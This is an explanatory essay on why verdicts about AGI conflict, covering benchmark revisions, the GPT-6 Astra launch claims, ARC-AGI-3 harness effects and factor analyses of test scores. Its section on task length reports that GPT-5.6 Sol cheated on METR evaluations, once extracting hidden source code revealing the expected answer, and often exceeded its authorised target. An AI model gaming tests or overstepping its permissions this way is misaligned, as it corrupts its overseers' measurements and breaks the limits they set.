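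The only profiles in the paper are of three hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues think existing tests are not good enough to rate real ones, partly because many of the questions are public and there are large gaps in the coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. There are therefore no new ratings of GPT-4, GPT-5 or any other model to compare with the old ones, and nobody can yet say whether the new approach would rate them higher or lower.

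### Whether raters keep moving the threshold

Tests and rating schemes often change after AI models do well. ARC-AGI-2 came out soon after o3's success, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the GPQA Diamond science questions in September 2026 because models had saturated them. Some people charge that raters move the threshold whenever AI meets it. If so, the changes should also lower AI's ratings. Their timing alone is weak evidence of bad faith, because testers have little use for a harder test until models do well on the current one.

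METR's new tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and lowered GPT-4's. Artificial Analysis' regrading in August 2026 raised scores slightly. DeepMind's newer comparison group is less skilled than its older one.

A goal can shift only if somebody has already set one. Suppose a rater announces that any model scoring 85% on a test is at Level 2, and Heron scores 87%. The rater then finds errors in the answer key, marks every model again, and Heron drops to 83%. This is a correction, because the errors needed fixing whatever Heron scored. If the rater decides instead that Level 2 now requires 95%, the goal has shifted. The case is harder to judge if the rater realises that the test left out memory and adds memory questions. This can improve the test, but the rater should admit that Heron met the published standard and give the new standard a new name or version number.

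A change to a test or rating scheme should have a reason that would hold whatever the latest model had scored. The rater should apply the change to every model, including those the rater favours, and keep the old results available. It also helps if the rater planned the change before seeing the latest model's result.

METR's removal of the faulty penalty is the clearest correction, because it fixed an error and applied to all the models. The new set of tasks also counts as a correction, though less clearly. METR had good reasons to remove broken tasks and add long ones, and it published the old and new estimates side by side. But without a strict rule for selecting tasks, outsiders can't rule out that another equally reasonable selection would have changed GPT-5's estimate by much less than 55%.

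ARC-AGI-2 also passes, because ARC Prize had planned it long before o3 and kept o3's earlier scores. Artificial Analysis, by contrast, makes its index harder because models are doing well on it, which is close to what the critics describe. But the index has no pass mark, so a lower score doesn't reverse an earlier verdict. Some of the company's reasons for changing the index also don't depend on how well models do. During September 2026, it raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from about 20% to 45% to make cheating harder. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the changes in each version. The shift from exam questions to many-step work goes beyond correcting the index, because it changes what the company means by "intelligence". The company also had some choice over the timing, since it says it had held back updates to keep the index stable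 during major launches.

A better harness usually helps the AI. A rater who accepts a higher score from a custom harness for one model should give rival models a similar chance to use one.

The 2025 revision of "Levels of AGI" changed a name but kept the thresholds, so it did not shift the goal. Its fault is that it kept old ratings without checking them against new models. Whether the 2026 framework shifted the goal is harder to judge. Burnell and colleagues present the earlier levels as a first step and do not withdraw them, but they changed both the comparison group and the rule for combining results after models had improved a great deal. DeepMind could address the concern about a shifting goal by rating one real system under both schemes and publishing the two results together.

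## September 2026 onward: Conflicting verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. A few days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". ARC Prize, whose test produced the launch's most striking score, declined to call Astra AGI.

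### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman's statements vary in strength. At the briefing, a reporter asked him whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. He answered that the term was no longer a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack that Siegler quotes. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said "we're into the AGI era now", but added that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the one before Astra, Astra itself or the next one, which makes the claim hard to disprove.

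His main reason was computer use, which he thought could be considered the start of the AGI era (Fortune, 2026). Until recently, developers had to write a connector for each program they wanted an AI to operate, and many programs had no interface for one. Brockman told Stratechery that an AI that reads the screen and works the mouse and keyboard is "almost this universal connector". This ability greatly widens the range of work an AI can attempt, but it doesn't show how well the AI does that work.

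Other people at OpenAI were more reserved. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that about a week before the launch, Sam Altman said OpenAI was not quite at AGI but by the end of 2026 would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI. At about the same time, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, estimated that the company was 80% of the way there.

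Altman had also recently complained on the *Sources* podcast that AGI was "very poorly defined". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) also quotes him calling it an "irrelevant marketing term", but 吴 (2026) writes in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that he only came close to calling it that.

Huang's post is weaker evidence than Brockman's remarks. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train models like Astra, and 吴 notes that Huang mentioned Nvidia's own systems in the same post. Huang had also said on a podcast in March 2026 that he thought AGI had already been achieved, in which case it can't have arrived with Astra in September.

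### The first objections

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. He confidently predicted that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at".

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions. OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work", and she noted that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. She concluded from the public evidence that Astra had not achieved AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. The lack of a stable definition is, however, a good reason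 to withhold a verdict altogether rather than to rule Astra out.

Two researchers who helped establish the field of AGI also thought current systems fell short. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first complaint is odd if the standard is human level, since an AI that could do everything Goertzel can do would do very well by that standard. His point about creativity is more substantial, though he offered no test of it. Joscha Bach said a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet or use vast computing power for the simplest query. The system he described would have read far less than people and would learn and reason much better than they do, so his standard is well above human level.

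Agüera y Arcas agreed with Huang that AGI existed but dated it to the first language models, as he had in 2023. He now argues that language is an "AGI-complete" task. To predict the next word well, a model has to learn a great deal about the world, and once it can handle language, users can ask it for an open-ended range of things. In people, by contrast, brain damage can take away speech and leave mathematical ability intact. On his account, Astra is a better AGI than its predecessors but not the first.

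Huxiu also argues that the dispute would have ended if AI had really crossed the threshold. This doesn't follow, because people who define AGI differently could keep disagreeing after any achievement.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The launch publicity relied heavily on ARC-AGI-3, the third test from ARC Prize. The first two tests used static puzzles with worked examples, while ARC-AGI-3 uses small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to experiment to learn the controls and the goal, then plan how to reach it.

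ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and says that people can solve all of the games. The test also measures how many actions a player needs. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it. The baseline excludes people who gave up, so it is somewhat harder to beat than a true average.

A game takes many turns, and the harness determines what a model retains between them. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model retains only what it writes down. Astra wrote its notes in a compressed code, with entries such as "extend8 to3" for a move in a plan. With the Provider Adapter harness, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning and a condensed version of long conversations. Astra's headline scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider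 Adapter harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline scores also come from different effort settings. The gap is 36 points when both use maximum effort and about 80 when both use low effort. Effort hardly affects the score with the Provider Adapter, presumably because the model no longer has to rebuild its understanding of the game from its notes.

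ARC Prize says that the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. The human players had no scratch pad, but they kept their train of thought between moves, so in that respect the Provider Adapter is the fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and Astra is still some way from doing so.

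### Comparing Astra with earlier models

The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra at 99.9% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7.8%. According to a footnote, Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web had itself published the mismatched comparison at launch.

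That is still an enormous improvement. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, 0.43%. In July 2026, before Astra came out, OpenAI reported that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled its scores on the public games. Tripling Sol's 7.8% would bring it to only about 23%, so most of the gap between the two models would probably remain.

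But a near-perfect score doesn't set Astra apart from its rivals. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this after testing Astra. Its reason is that the games are narrow, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people deal with. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a set of small games can't cover every such skill. Walsh similarly told Information Age that the test measures one part of intelligence and leaves out many others.

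ARC Prize did concede that it was wrong to predict that AI would need many more actions than people, even on games it could solve. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. As with o3 on the first test, this counts only the experience Astra gained during the test, not what it learned in training. But it is still strong evidence about how much exploring a player needs in an unfamiliar game, and it contradicts the idea that AI solves such games only by trial and error.

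ARC Prize's refusal seems justified and was consistent with its earlier statements. The new tests it is considering fit those statements less clearly. They would measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning an AI's ability to improve itself repeatedly. After o3, ARC Prize had tied AGI to tasks that are easy for regular people, and open-ended innovation is not easy for them. The tests could be very useful, but if ARC Prize treated failure as evidence against AGI, it would be applying a stricter standard than the one it set in 2024.

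### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, took a broader approach a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or threshold. It therefore assesses Astra against the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, while acknowledging that none is generally accepted.

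Some of the comparison's evidence comes from Astra itself. ARC Prize ran the games independently, and OpenAI reported results for mathematics, computer use, programming and several other fields. For two of the oldest ideas, the evidence comes from earlier models, and the comparison lists "Prior GPT evidence" as Astra's result. One is Turing's Imitation Game, which tests whether a machine can converse like a person. The other is the Lovelace Test, which tests whether a machine can create something that its designers can't explain by how they built it.

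Carrying over the Turing result to Astra is fairly safe, because a newer model can probably still hold a humanlike conversation. Carrying over the Lovelace Test result is riskier, because whether designers can explain a system's creations depends on how that system works, and OpenAI trained Astra differently from its predecessors.

AGI Society also says that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence. Its list of proposals includes the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee. None of the results OpenAI published at launch involve a robot. That gap doesn't matter to a rater who considers physical skills optional, as DeepMind's 2023 paper does, but for a rater who requires them, the comparison doesn't settle whether Astra counts as AGI.

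Gary Marcus replied to Huang with a checklist, which the comparison includes. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed ten very different tasks and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The list improves on most objections to AGI claims because Marcus can't easily add a requirement after a model meets it.

AGI Society also distinguishes Astra's work from that of other OpenAI systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The work is therefore evidence about OpenAI's systems in general, but crediting Astra with the proof would be a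 mistake.

### Mathematics and office work

Astra's scores in OpenAI's launch table are much higher for mathematics than for office and professional work.

| Test | Kind of work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 53.6% | 59.3% |
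| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% |

吴 concludes that Astra approaches or exceeds people when the rules are clear and somebody can check the answer, but often fails when a job is long and its goal is vague. This fits the table and is probably right as a rough description. But the percentages are not on a common scale, since a mathematics problem may be much harder for people than an office task, and the table has no human scores. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 also can't be compared directly with the 72.4% that people scored on the original OSWorld, because the tests are different.

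The office score also improved the most, more than doubling from Sol to Astra. Astra still fails at most office workflows, so a reader's verdict may depend on whether they consider its current score or how quickly it is improving.

OpenAI did not report a result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work. EconoTimes (2026) says this leaves open whether Astra meets the economic standard in OpenAI's definition of AGI. The omission doesn't show that the result was bad, but GDPval was the test closest to the wording of OpenAI's charter, and OpenAI was talking about the AGI era without reporting a result on it.

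Outside tests gave mixed results. According to The Next Web, Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored about 80 Elo points higher than Sol on long knowledge-work assignments but about 80 points lower on a test weighted by economic importance. In Elo, a rating system from chess, a competitor with an 80-point lead is expected to win about 61% of the time, so both differences were noticeable but not huge.

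Overall rankings also disagreed. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra came first on Epoch AI's index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and Sol at 162. The version of Artificial Analysis' index current at the launch had Astra at 61, level with Sol and about five points behind Fable 5.1. If Astra is AGI because of its general ability, Fable 5.1 has nearly as good a claim by Epoch AI's index and a better one by Artificial Analysis'. Brockman can reply that his case depended on computer use, but that is a narrower basis for calling a system general.

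Small differences between the launch scores don't mean much. According to The Next Web, the journalist Emily Forlini compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that five figures had changed after publication. Fable 5.1's mathematics score went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the set-up and the run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, called the practice "benchmaxxing", meaning rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI considered such changes routine in the last hours before a launch and suggested that companies should explain them. The large contrast between mathematics and office work remains despite these changes.

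One of Astra's improvements, asking the user for missing details, could lower its autonomy level. Huxiu describes a demonstration in which OpenAI asked two models to build a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds without asking a question, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. Asking was plainly the better choice in this case, but on the user-role scale of Feng and colleagues, an agent that consults its user more is less autonomous.

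### Task length at higher reliability

Huxiu also reports that Astra's independent working time falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. These figures look like METR time horizons, which don't measure working time, and they may not be Astra's. METR gave Claude Opus 4.6, a much older model, a horizon of about 12 hours. METR's warning about horizons above 16 hours came in May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Astra would probably also score well above 12 hours, so the figures need METR's confirmation before they can be attributed to Astra.

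The general effect is real. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which is about 5.5 times shorter. The size of the drop depends on β, the steepness in METR's formula. A success rate of 80% means that

(*t*/*h*)^β = 1/4

where *t* is the task length and *h* is the 50% horizon. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's figures imply a β of about 0.8. A fall from 12 hours to 70 minutes, roughly a factor of ten, would imply about 0.6. The flatter the curve, the more task length a user has to give up in exchange for reliability.

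Newer models have also made the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, because counting runs with cheating as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

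Cheating may be less of a problem with Astra. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. But METR's tasks offer different opportunities to cheat. METR described the general trend in the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that they "are getting harder to measure".

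### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google published a set of 544 easy questions that partly tested Walsh's prediction about trivial failures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure how consistently a model succeeds at simple tasks, because most tests measure whether it can succeed at hard ones. For one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. For another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

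The questions come in families of four, with an original and three close variants. Five models from several companies each tried every candidate question four times, and the researchers kept only the questions that got at least one wrong answer. Reviewers also had to agree that a question was simple, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a leading model's failure on it would seem absurd.

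Kelly and colleagues then tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of Astra, was the most consistent at 92.4%.

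A rule like this inevitably lowers scores somewhat. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, gets each answer right 97% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time, and 16 in a row about 61%. People would lose points too, because anyone can occasionally miscount mugs.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving a model more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. The best five models could solve every family at least some of the time, so they mostly had the ability but failed to use it reliably.

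Walsh seems to have been right that simple failures would turn up, if the results for GPT-6.2 Astra are a fair guide to the original Astra. The exam doesn't measure how common such failures are in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that models had already got wrong. A random sample of easy questions would surely produce fewer mistakes. DeepMind's 2023 paper left open whether a handful of such mistakes should disqualify a system.

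## The unstated criteria that make the verdicts differ

Most schemes don't specify how reliable an AGI has to be, so more testing can't settle whether a few simple mistakes should disqualify a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra. They also differ on what counts as progress, whom to compare the system with and how to combine the results.

| Scheme | Unit of achievement | Comparison group | Aggregation rule | Required reliability | Tools allowed | Ability or actual use | Who rates |
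|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's levels (2023) | Tasks done | Adults skilled at each task; unskilled people for Level 1 | "Most" tasks, share not set | Not stated | Not settled | Ability | DeepMind, by estimate |
| OpenAI's five stages | Kinds of work | People with doctorates, at stage two only | None | Not stated | None for the person at stage two; not stated for the AI | Unclear | OpenAI |
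| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | "Humans" | "Most" work | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear | OpenAI |
| Cognitive battery (2025) | Mental abilities | Well-educated adult | Sum of ten equal areas | A pass mark on many tests | External tools off, with exceptions | Ability | Anyone, by hand |
| ARC-AGI tests | New skills learned | Members of the public | Share of puzzles solved; ARC-AGI-3 also counts actions | One right answer in two tries on the grid puzzles | Depends on the harness | Ability | ARC Prize |
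| DeepMind's profiles (2026) | Mental faculties | Representative adults with upper secondary education | None; ten separate percentiles | Not stated | Built-in tools; people get the same external tools | Ability | Testers, with an outside check |
| METR's time horizon | Length of task | Skilled professionals | A curve fitted across tasks | 50%, or 80% in a stricter version | METR's harness | Ability | METR |
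| User-role autonomy levels | Freedom from supervision | None | Least help the agent needs to succeed | Tester chooses | Whatever the product has | How the product is set up | Researchers, mostly from public documents |

Only the time horizon has a definite success rate. The battery's pass marks look similar, but they limit the number of wrong answers, so a model can pass while answering the same question differently on different days.

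The comparison group is often just "humans". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) lists several ways to read that word in AI companies' definitions: the best person at each task, a randomly selected person, an average over everyone, or humanity's combined abilities. A model could easily beat a randomly selected person at contract law and still lose to the best lawyer.

The difference between ability and use matters most for definitions based on work. Suppose an AI could do most of what accountants do, but few firms have adopted it. Under the charter's wording, one rater could count that work because the AI can do it, while another could count it only once the AI is doing it. Aguilera Briones points out that the first rater would find it hard to establish that an AI can do a job without deploying it.

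### One system under several rules

Suppose a testing firm measures Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, in ten areas and records the share of people it outperforms in each.

| Area | All adults | Well-educated adults | People skilled in the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 90 | 78 | 61 |
| Reading and writing | 95 | 87 | 74 |
| Mathematics | 95 | 87 | 74 |
| Reasoning | 70 | 51 | 32 |
| Working memory | 50 | 31 | 16 |
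| Storing new memories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recalling facts | 40 | 23 | 11 |
| Vision | 40 | 23 | 11 |
| Hearing | 60 | 40 | 23 |
| Speed | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| Average | 57 | 44 | 31 |
| Areas at or above the median | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Heron averages 57 when compared with all adults. This is not comparable to GPT-5's 57% on the battery, which is a total of points. Heron reaches the median in six of the ten areas, so a rater who requires a majority of areas passes it, but one who requires 90% fails it. A rater who goes by the weakest area gives it zero, and Fourati's stricter average would put it between zero and 57.

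The other two columns change only the comparison group. Their figures are based on the assumptions that skill in each area follows a bell curve, that well-educated adults are half a standard deviation better than adults in general, and that people skilled in the area are a full standard deviation better. Heron gives the same answers in every column, but it no longer has a majority against either of the stronger groups. Two raters could both use the majority rule, say they compared Heron with "humans", and reach opposite verdicts.

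Reliability can also change the result. Suppose the reasoning test has 100 problems. Heron gets 60 right on every try, another 20 on half its tries, and the rest never, so it averages 70. The median adult averages 65. If Heron gets four tries and needs only one right answer per problem, its score rises to about 79. If all four answers must be right, its score falls to about 61, which is below the adult median. Heron then reaches the median in only five areas and loses its majority even when compared with all adults.

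But the strict rule is unfair if the firm applies it only to Heron. Suppose the median adult gets 50 problems right every time and another 30 half the time. This also gives an average of 65, but the adult would get only about 52 right four times in a row, so Heron would be ahead again. A consistency score for a model is hard to interpret without one for people.

Tools mostly affect the weak areas. If the firm allows a notes file and Heron's score for storing memories rises to 60, the average against all adults rises only six points, to 63, but the weakest-area score rises from 0 to 30. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that changing the harness can make at least that much difference.

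### Sorting definitions by what they count

In a June 2026 paper, Aguilera Briones sorted definitions of AGI by the unit of achievement each one uses. He identified five families and a sixth position whose supporters refuse to count anything. He then used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

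| Family | What it counts | Example | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Tasks done better than people | A composite definition | AGI, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Economic | Human work replaced | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence on replaced labour |
| Capability levels | Position on a grid of depth and breadth | DeepMind's levels | "Emerging", so not yet AGI in the usual sense |
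| Psychometric | Profile of mental abilities | The cognitive battery | Not AGI, mainly because of memory |
| Skill learning | Efficiency at learning new tasks | Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests | Not AGI, because scores on new puzzles were low |
| Deflationary | Nothing | The view that no single definition is possible | No verdict |

He thinks the claim is persuasive because it combines a lenient unit, "many" tasks, with a comparison group that sounds demanding, the "well-educated adult." The battery uses the same comparison group but requires a system to match that adult in every area. Heron beats the median well-educated adult in four areas, which someone could call "many," but it fails the battery's standard because it can't store new memories.

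Aguilera Briones also scored the families low, partial or high on five criteria: whether a definition can be tested, requires breadth, takes a position on autonomy, specifies the comparison group and produces results that stay comparable over time. The performance family scored partial on testability and low on everything else. The psychometric and skill-learning families did best, with three highs and two partials each. He concluded that the definitions most favourable to claims of AGI are also the vaguest about the comparison group and the least stable.

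One author did all the scoring, which matters most for the performance family because he also wrote its definition, using common phrasings and leaving "human" unspecified. The family's low score for the comparison group therefore follows from his wording. He found the same split when he regrouped the definitions in a second way, but he points out that this was not an independent test.

Another weakness of the sorting is that DeepMind's levels also count tasks done better than people, which is the performance family's unit. If the two families still give different verdicts, the cause must be something else, such as DeepMind's requirement of "most" tasks or its comparison with skilled adults. The unit of achievement explains only part of the disagreement.

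Some of the evidence is also out of date. The verdict for skill learning relied on a 2025 competition in which the best entry solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, although the claim is about commercial systems rather than competition entries. After Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a rater would now need a different reason to withhold the label, such as ARC Prize's objection that the games are narrow.

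People who think AGI has arrived can reply that the battery and the puzzles set the standard in the wrong place. They can ask why a system that does most of what a well-educated adult is paid to do should need the adult's kind of memory. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has force, but says it is an argument for choosing one definition over another and that people should make it openly.

### Evidence for a common factor

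Aguilera Briones maintains that the best-known schemes measure different quantities. However, a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others, which seems to be evidence against this claim.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a common factor in the scores of 19 language models on five tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum, called the first component, explained 90% of the variance. The equivalent figure for people is typically 40% to 60%.

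All five tests had nearly equal weights, so the component is close to a plain average of the standardised scores. In that case, its share of the variance with five tests is roughly

(1 + 4*r*) / 5

where *r* is the average correlation between two tests. A share of 90% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88, which is very high.

Krakauer's scores for individual models need care. He gave the lowest model in the sample 0 and the highest 100, and placed the others in proportion:

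Score = 100 × (*x* − *x*_min) / (*x*_max − *x*_min)

Here *x* is a model's value on the first component. Llama 2 70B Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, got 0 and o1-preview got 100. GPT-4 got 58, which means it was 58% of the way from the weakest model to the strongest. Adding a model 1.5 times as far above Llama 2 as o1-preview was, without changing the weights, would lower o1-preview to 67 and GPT-4 to 39. The score of 100 does not mean that o1-preview was AGI, and GPT-4's 58 does not contradict the 27% that Hendrycks and colleagues gave it.

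Much of the common factor arises because newer models tend to be better at everything, which makes any two tests correlate. Similarly, among children aged 3 to 15, the taller ones know more words because they are older. But height and vocabulary are different quantities, and the link between them is weak among children of the same age.

Most of the correlation between AI tests remains when Krakauer removes the time trend. The average correlation falls to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance falls to 77%. Among models released at about the same time, those that do well on one test therefore still tend to do well on the others.

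The "fall" in his title refers to this share when measured over shorter periods. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, but results on different tests became less closely correlated. Krakauer attributes this to companies specialising in different methods and skills.

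That may be right, but seven models per period are very few, and the correlations could also have fallen without anyone specialising. As scores approach a test's maximum, the real differences between models shrink and chance accounts for more of the differences that remain, which lowers the correlations. Krakauer also reports a share of 64% for the period after September 2024, but it comes from four models on four tests, and he acknowledges that he cannot test it statistically.

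Larger samples support a strong common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 tests. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the first component explains 79% of the variance across 96 model set-ups and 12 tests. Both papers used data from Artificial Analysis, so their results are not fully independent.

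The share is smaller with a wider mix of tests. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures only about half the variance. A much weaker second component picks out models that are good at multi-step computer work but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the highest-scoring models on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The component is only borderline significant, but it matches Anthropic's apparent priorities.

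Zhu also tested how much information a single number leaves out. He withheld four tests of professional or multi-step work, one at a time, and predicted each one's scores from the other 11 tests. A simple average of the 11 explained 77% of the variation in the withheld scores, and three separate factors explained 81%. This small gain disappeared with a different family of prediction methods.

None of this shows that the models have one underlying ability. Epoch AI describes two possibilities that would produce much the same test scores. A single deep ability may improve everything, or developers may be working separately on many abilities at once because customers want them all.

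The common factor therefore shows that several quantities have risen together, as height and vocabulary do in children. This is consistent with the view that the schemes measure different quantities. One number can reveal a lot about which of two models is generally stronger, but that doesn't mean any scheme's label can replace another's.

This kind of analysis also cannot detect when every model lacks an ability, because it relies on differences between models. If all 19 models scored zero for storing new memories, adding a memory test would not weaken the common factor. Yet that zero could determine whether a rater calls any of them AGI.

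We also can't tell from a common factor among models where people would rank. GPT-5 pro beat human experts on the GPQA science questions, but the released o3 failed nearly all of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which ARC Prize considered easy for people. Where people rank relative to the models depends on the test, so the choice of tasks can change a model's label while barely affecting the ranking of models.

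### Agreement on order and disagreement on labels

Schemes that track general ability can rank models released far apart in much the same order. The battery and METR's time horizon both put GPT-5 well above GPT-4, and Krakauer's index puts o1-preview well above GPT-4. Two people can agree that GPT-5 is the stronger model even if one thinks GPT-4 was already AGI and the other thinks GPT-5 was barely halfway there.

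*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares two capability indexes built from different tests. The indexes ranked 118 model versions almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 means the same order. Between pairs of individual tests, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds.

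A high rank correlation between two indexes can hide disagreement about models released in the same year. Suppose two indexes rank ten models, released two a year over five years. Both rank newer pairs above older ones, but they disagree about which model is better within every pair. Their rank correlation is still 0.94, which would not help a buyer choose between this year's two models.

Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises its correlations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that a single capability number predicts most scores well, but that one model can still be better at programming while another is better at understanding images. The Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis indexes, for example, ranked Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 differently.

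Autonomy levels are an exception even across generations, since most of them don't measure ability.

Two schemes could rank models in the same order and still label them differently, because each can set its threshold anywhere. *Frontier Lag* (2026) says Epoch AI's index supports only comparisons between models, not standalone claims about absolute capability. To get from "stronger than GPT-5" to "AGI", a rater has to add a standard from outside the index, and that standard depends on the same choices about people, tasks and reliability.

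### Whether commercial interests explain the rest

Many raters have a stake in the verdict. OpenAI and Google, for example, rate their own products. A simple explanation for the disagreement would be that each rater picks the verdict that benefits it most.

Aguilera Briones observes that saying AGI has arrived may help a company raise money, while saying it is still far off may help it avoid regulation. Because a company can gain from either verdict, its commercial interest doesn't predict which one it will give.

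People at the same company also disagree, and the company's financial interests can't by themselves explain why. Agüera y Arcas and the DeepMind team all worked for Google when they reached different verdicts on the 2023 models, which included Google's Bard. OpenAI's Brockman and Altman disagreed in 2026 over whether the company had reached AGI.

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft provides a better test because it gave the AGI label a direct commercial value. According to Aguilera Briones, the terms in force from 2019 let OpenAI make the initial decision about whether it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they changed the terms again so that the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones.

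OpenAI did not declare AGI early, even though a declaration could have put its later technology outside Microsoft's licence. In August 2025, Altman still denied that GPT-5 was AGI. Brockman welcomed the AGI era only after the two companies had removed most of the contractual consequences of declaring AGI.

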